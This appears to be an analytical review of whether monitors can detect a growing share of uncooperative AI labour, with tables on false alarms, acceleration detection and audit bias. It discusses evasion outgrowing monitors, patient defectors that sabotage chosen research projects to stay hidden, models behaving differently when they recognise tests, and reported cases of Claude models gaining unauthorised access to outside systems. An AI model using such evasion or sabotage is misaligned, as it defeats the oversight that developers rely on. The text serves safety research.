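EleutherAI tested how informative the reading is under these constraints, using 900 sampled worlds. The rule was to check whether the reading was above today's central value of about 2.5%. A good outcome means the uncooperative share ends below 10%, which happens in 35% of the worlds. The last two rows of the table are approximate figures derived from the published percentages.

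| | At parity | At five times parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if the reading is at or below today's | 60% | 79% |
| Chance of a good outcome if the reading is above today's | 29% | 22% |
| Good worlds that raise a false alarm | 67% | 49% |
| Bad worlds that raise no alarm | 12% | 7% |

At parity, the reading is above today's level in about four fifths of all worlds, including two thirds of the good ones. Because a high reading is so common, seeing one lowers the estimated chance of a good world only a little, from 35% to 29%. A low reading is rarer and more informative.

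The rule works at all because uncooperative labour takes time to become hard to detect. New evasion adds to a much larger stock of things that are hard to observe for ordinary reasons, so at first it barely changes what monitors catch. At the central estimate, accidental leakage alone would never push the uncooperative share much above 5%. A bad outcome requires misbehaviour to lead to more misbehaviour, which makes the true share rise faster and faster, and the reading usually rises with it.

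Waiting makes the rule more accurate but leaves less time. At EleutherAI's central growth rate, AI labour reaches five times human labour about a year after parity. The central path is then about five months from crossing the 10% line. Among the worlds that end above 20%, the fastest quarter had crossed that level more than half a year earlier.

The signal is also small. Under the published equations, the central path's reading is about 3% at parity and 4% at five times parity, so an observer at parity would have to notice a rise of half a percentage point. The deception rates OpenAI reported for its production traffic varied between 1.6% and 7.7% from one model to the next, so its monitors could easily have missed such a rise or raised a false alarm.

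The percentages in the table depend on the sampled ranges as well as on the reading. A low reading at parity multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 2.8. Someone who started with a 10% chance of a good outcome, instead of 35%, would end up at about 24% instead of 60%.

A longer record does not remove the problem, because for every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad path whose reading stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Two points is a loose standard for a match when the reading itself is 2.5%, and steadier measurements might separate some of these pairs. However, by parity, a third of the sampled worlds were already more than one point away from every good path, so observers could recognise some bad paths early. EleutherAI concludes that observers can use the reading to detect danger but not to certify safety.

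### Sudden and gradual failures

A sudden failure should be easier to see than a gradual one. The table compares two invented paths with the same start and end.

| | Sudden: true share | Observed fraction | Reading | Gradual: true share | Observed fraction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 25% | 40% | 10% | 11% | 22% | 2.5% |
| End | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |

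On the sudden path, a large amount of uncooperative labour appears before it has done much work on evasion. The reading quadruples, then falls as evasion catches up. On the gradual path, evasion grows in step with the uncooperative share, so the reading stays constant.

The hump would not last long. In the equations, the stock of evasion covers about two thirds of the distance to its new level each time AI labour grows 2.7-fold, which takes about seven months if AI labour doubles every five months. A company that measured misbehaviour only when it released a major model could miss much of the hump. It could also dismiss the hump as the effect of a new audit tool, since better tools also raise measured misbehaviour. Running the same tool on the previous model would distinguish the two explanations.

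The argument assumes that newly uncooperative systems have no ready-made ways to hide. This is doubtful if they inherit such methods from earlier systems, or if their reasoning was already unreadable when their behaviour changed. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 thinks in an internal language that the model supervising it can no longer understand, although probes of its internal activity still show warning signs.

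For contrast, EleutherAI constructed a smooth path to near-total takeover with no obvious warning. To match today's reading, it had to assume that almost 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative and that monitors catch only about 7% of it. Its own lower limit for the share caught is 30%, so the path illustrates the danger but is unlikely to describe the present. For a failure to be completely invisible, monitoring would have to be much worse now than available tests suggest, or deteriorate steadily at about the rate that misbehaviour spreads.

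### How soon acceleration becomes detectable

A warning is also less useful when AI research is moving fast, because there are fewer months to respond. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating research from steady progress.

In the model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady progress, the average wait between improvements stays constant, so capability grows exponentially. Under acceleration, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. The observer records a set number of waits and then decides once between the two hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of error under either.

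Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. After k improvements, the logarithms of the accelerating and steady rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to k²ℓ². The total over n waits is then proportional to n³ℓ². The number of improvements needed to tell the two rates apart therefore scales as ℓ^(−2/3), and for small ℓ it is about 3.19ℓ^(−2/3).

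With the illustrative values from the research race and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, the results are:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
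| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If each improvement is small, an observer can compare many of the waiting times between improvements before capability has quadrupled. With large improvements, the observer has to watch most of the explosion to collect enough evidence.

These times are optimistic because Li and colleagues made the test as favourable to the observer as they could. The observer knows the steady rate and the exact strength of any acceleration in advance, and knows that any acceleration began at the start of the record. If the steady rate were unknown, the test would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. That would cut the average time left from ten months to about seven and a half for 1% improvements, and from under two months to about two weeks for doublings. If the strength of the acceleration were unknown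 and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. The result also does not cover an observer who repeats the test after every improvement, as a real monitor would want to, because each repetition adds a chance of a false alarm.

Real observers also can't count improvements as precisely as in the test. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later after someone found a sign error. But an AI company might notice acceleration sooner, because it has information that the test leaves out, such as how much of its research its agents are doing.

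Even an observer who knew every parameter would have trouble timing a response. If each improvement doubles capability, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The illustration starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance. Companies and governments would have to prepare such a response before any test for acceleration could justify using it.

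### Systems that wait for an opportunity

Patient defectors, which behave well while they wait for a rare chance to gain power undetected, are an extreme case of the identification problem. Johnston counts watching for such chances as uncooperative, even when the AI doesn't act on them. Suppose a quarter of AI labour watches for these chances but acts on them in only one task in a million, and monitors catch half of those acts. The measured uncooperative share would be about one in eight million, even though the true share is 25%.

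Catching only a small part of misbehaviour, such as a tenth, need not be a serious problem if that part is random, because it would still show which kinds exist and whether they were becoming more common. Patient defection is dangerous because what monitors see is not representative. In replying to this objection, Johnston assumes that there are few defectors at the start.

Whether defectors could stay hidden by sabotaging one piece of research in 50 depends on how well they choose their targets. Suppose that any one of three projects, out of 150, could produce the technique that exposes the defectors. If they sabotaged three projects at random, they would have about one chance in 550,000 of stopping all three that matter, but if they knew which ones those were, they could stop them all with the same effort. Johnston doubts that a small minority could choose so carefully, which is reasonable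 if the defectors are scattered systems but less so if they are a few systems that help to plan the research.

The most convincing reply is that the cooperative majority would be the first to discover any deliberate way of spreading defection, because its workforce is far larger. If defectors were 2% of the workforce and spent half their effort searching for one, the majority could match them with about 1% of its own effort. But developers would have to assign that labour, and the search also requires good judgment about where to look. The newest models' poor results on *TASTE* cast doubt on whether they have that judgment.

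Where defection spreads without deliberate effort, the warning would have to come from repeated audits of old models, and it could come late. If it took three rounds of audits, six months apart, to notice the change, AI labour would grow about twelvefold in that time at the central rate. That delay is longer than the central path takes to get from parity to the 10% line. EleutherAI acknowledges the delay and suggests that companies could build new AI with older, better-understood systems instead of their newest ones. This would slow progress but give auditors more time to detect changes.

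Monitors that read a model's internal activity are another defence, because a model waiting for an opportunity to defect might show signs of this internally long before it acts. Developers already look for a related internal state, in which the model recognises that it is being tested, but nobody has shown that they could find a model that is waiting to defect in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates as low the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

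Johnston's replies make undetected growth less likely when defectors are few and poorly placed. They do not help establish that defectors are few, so a warning system that relied on them could wrongly report a safe state from the beginning.

### Predictions and later evidence

EleutherAI lists several predictions but has so far found support for only one, that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same models. EleutherAI itself calls this a "postdiction", and it is a weak test because almost any theory in which audit tools improve would predict the same.

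Audits on old models have not levelled off as predicted, but Johnston's series covered only the Claude 4.5 to 4.8 generations, so this does not refute the prediction.

A search for serious incidents is a closer but narrower example. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The tests' designers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

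The first search had therefore found three of the four known cases, and a vastly larger one found no more after the fourth, as we would expect if discoveries were levelling off. However, the later searches improved mainly by covering more transcripts, not by recognising misbehaviour better, and unauthorised access leaves clearer traces than most behaviour classed as uncooperative in the model.

Another prediction is that detection will be worst for the most capable systems and the newest uses. The decline in monitorability that AISI observed in new models fits this prediction. The predicted hump after a sudden failure is untested because nobody has identified such a failure.

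The most distinctive prediction is that the curve of observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as self-propagation becomes more important, unless developers increase their efforts. If self-propagation causes a bend, researchers should also find misbehaviour passing between models or sessions, which would help distinguish it from other causes.

Later system cards are inconclusive. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, then reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. One reversal is not enough to establish a bend. A run of improvements would not refute the prediction either, because it applies only if safety efforts stay the same. The central path should also rise only slightly before parity.

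Such scores become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the figures for later models. Models internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice, in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

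The effect could be large enough to hide the rise that an audit would otherwise show. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model never misbehaves in those transcripts and that its tendency to misbehave elsewhere stays the same. An increase in their share from 32% to 43% would then lower the measured rate by about 16%. On EleutherAI's central path, the reading rises by about 18% between now and parity, so the audit would show almost no change. The bias could also raise the measured rate, as it sometimes did with Gemini models. Developers could measure the effect by suppressing a model's recognition of tests and repeating the audit, or by comparing audit results with behaviour in real use.
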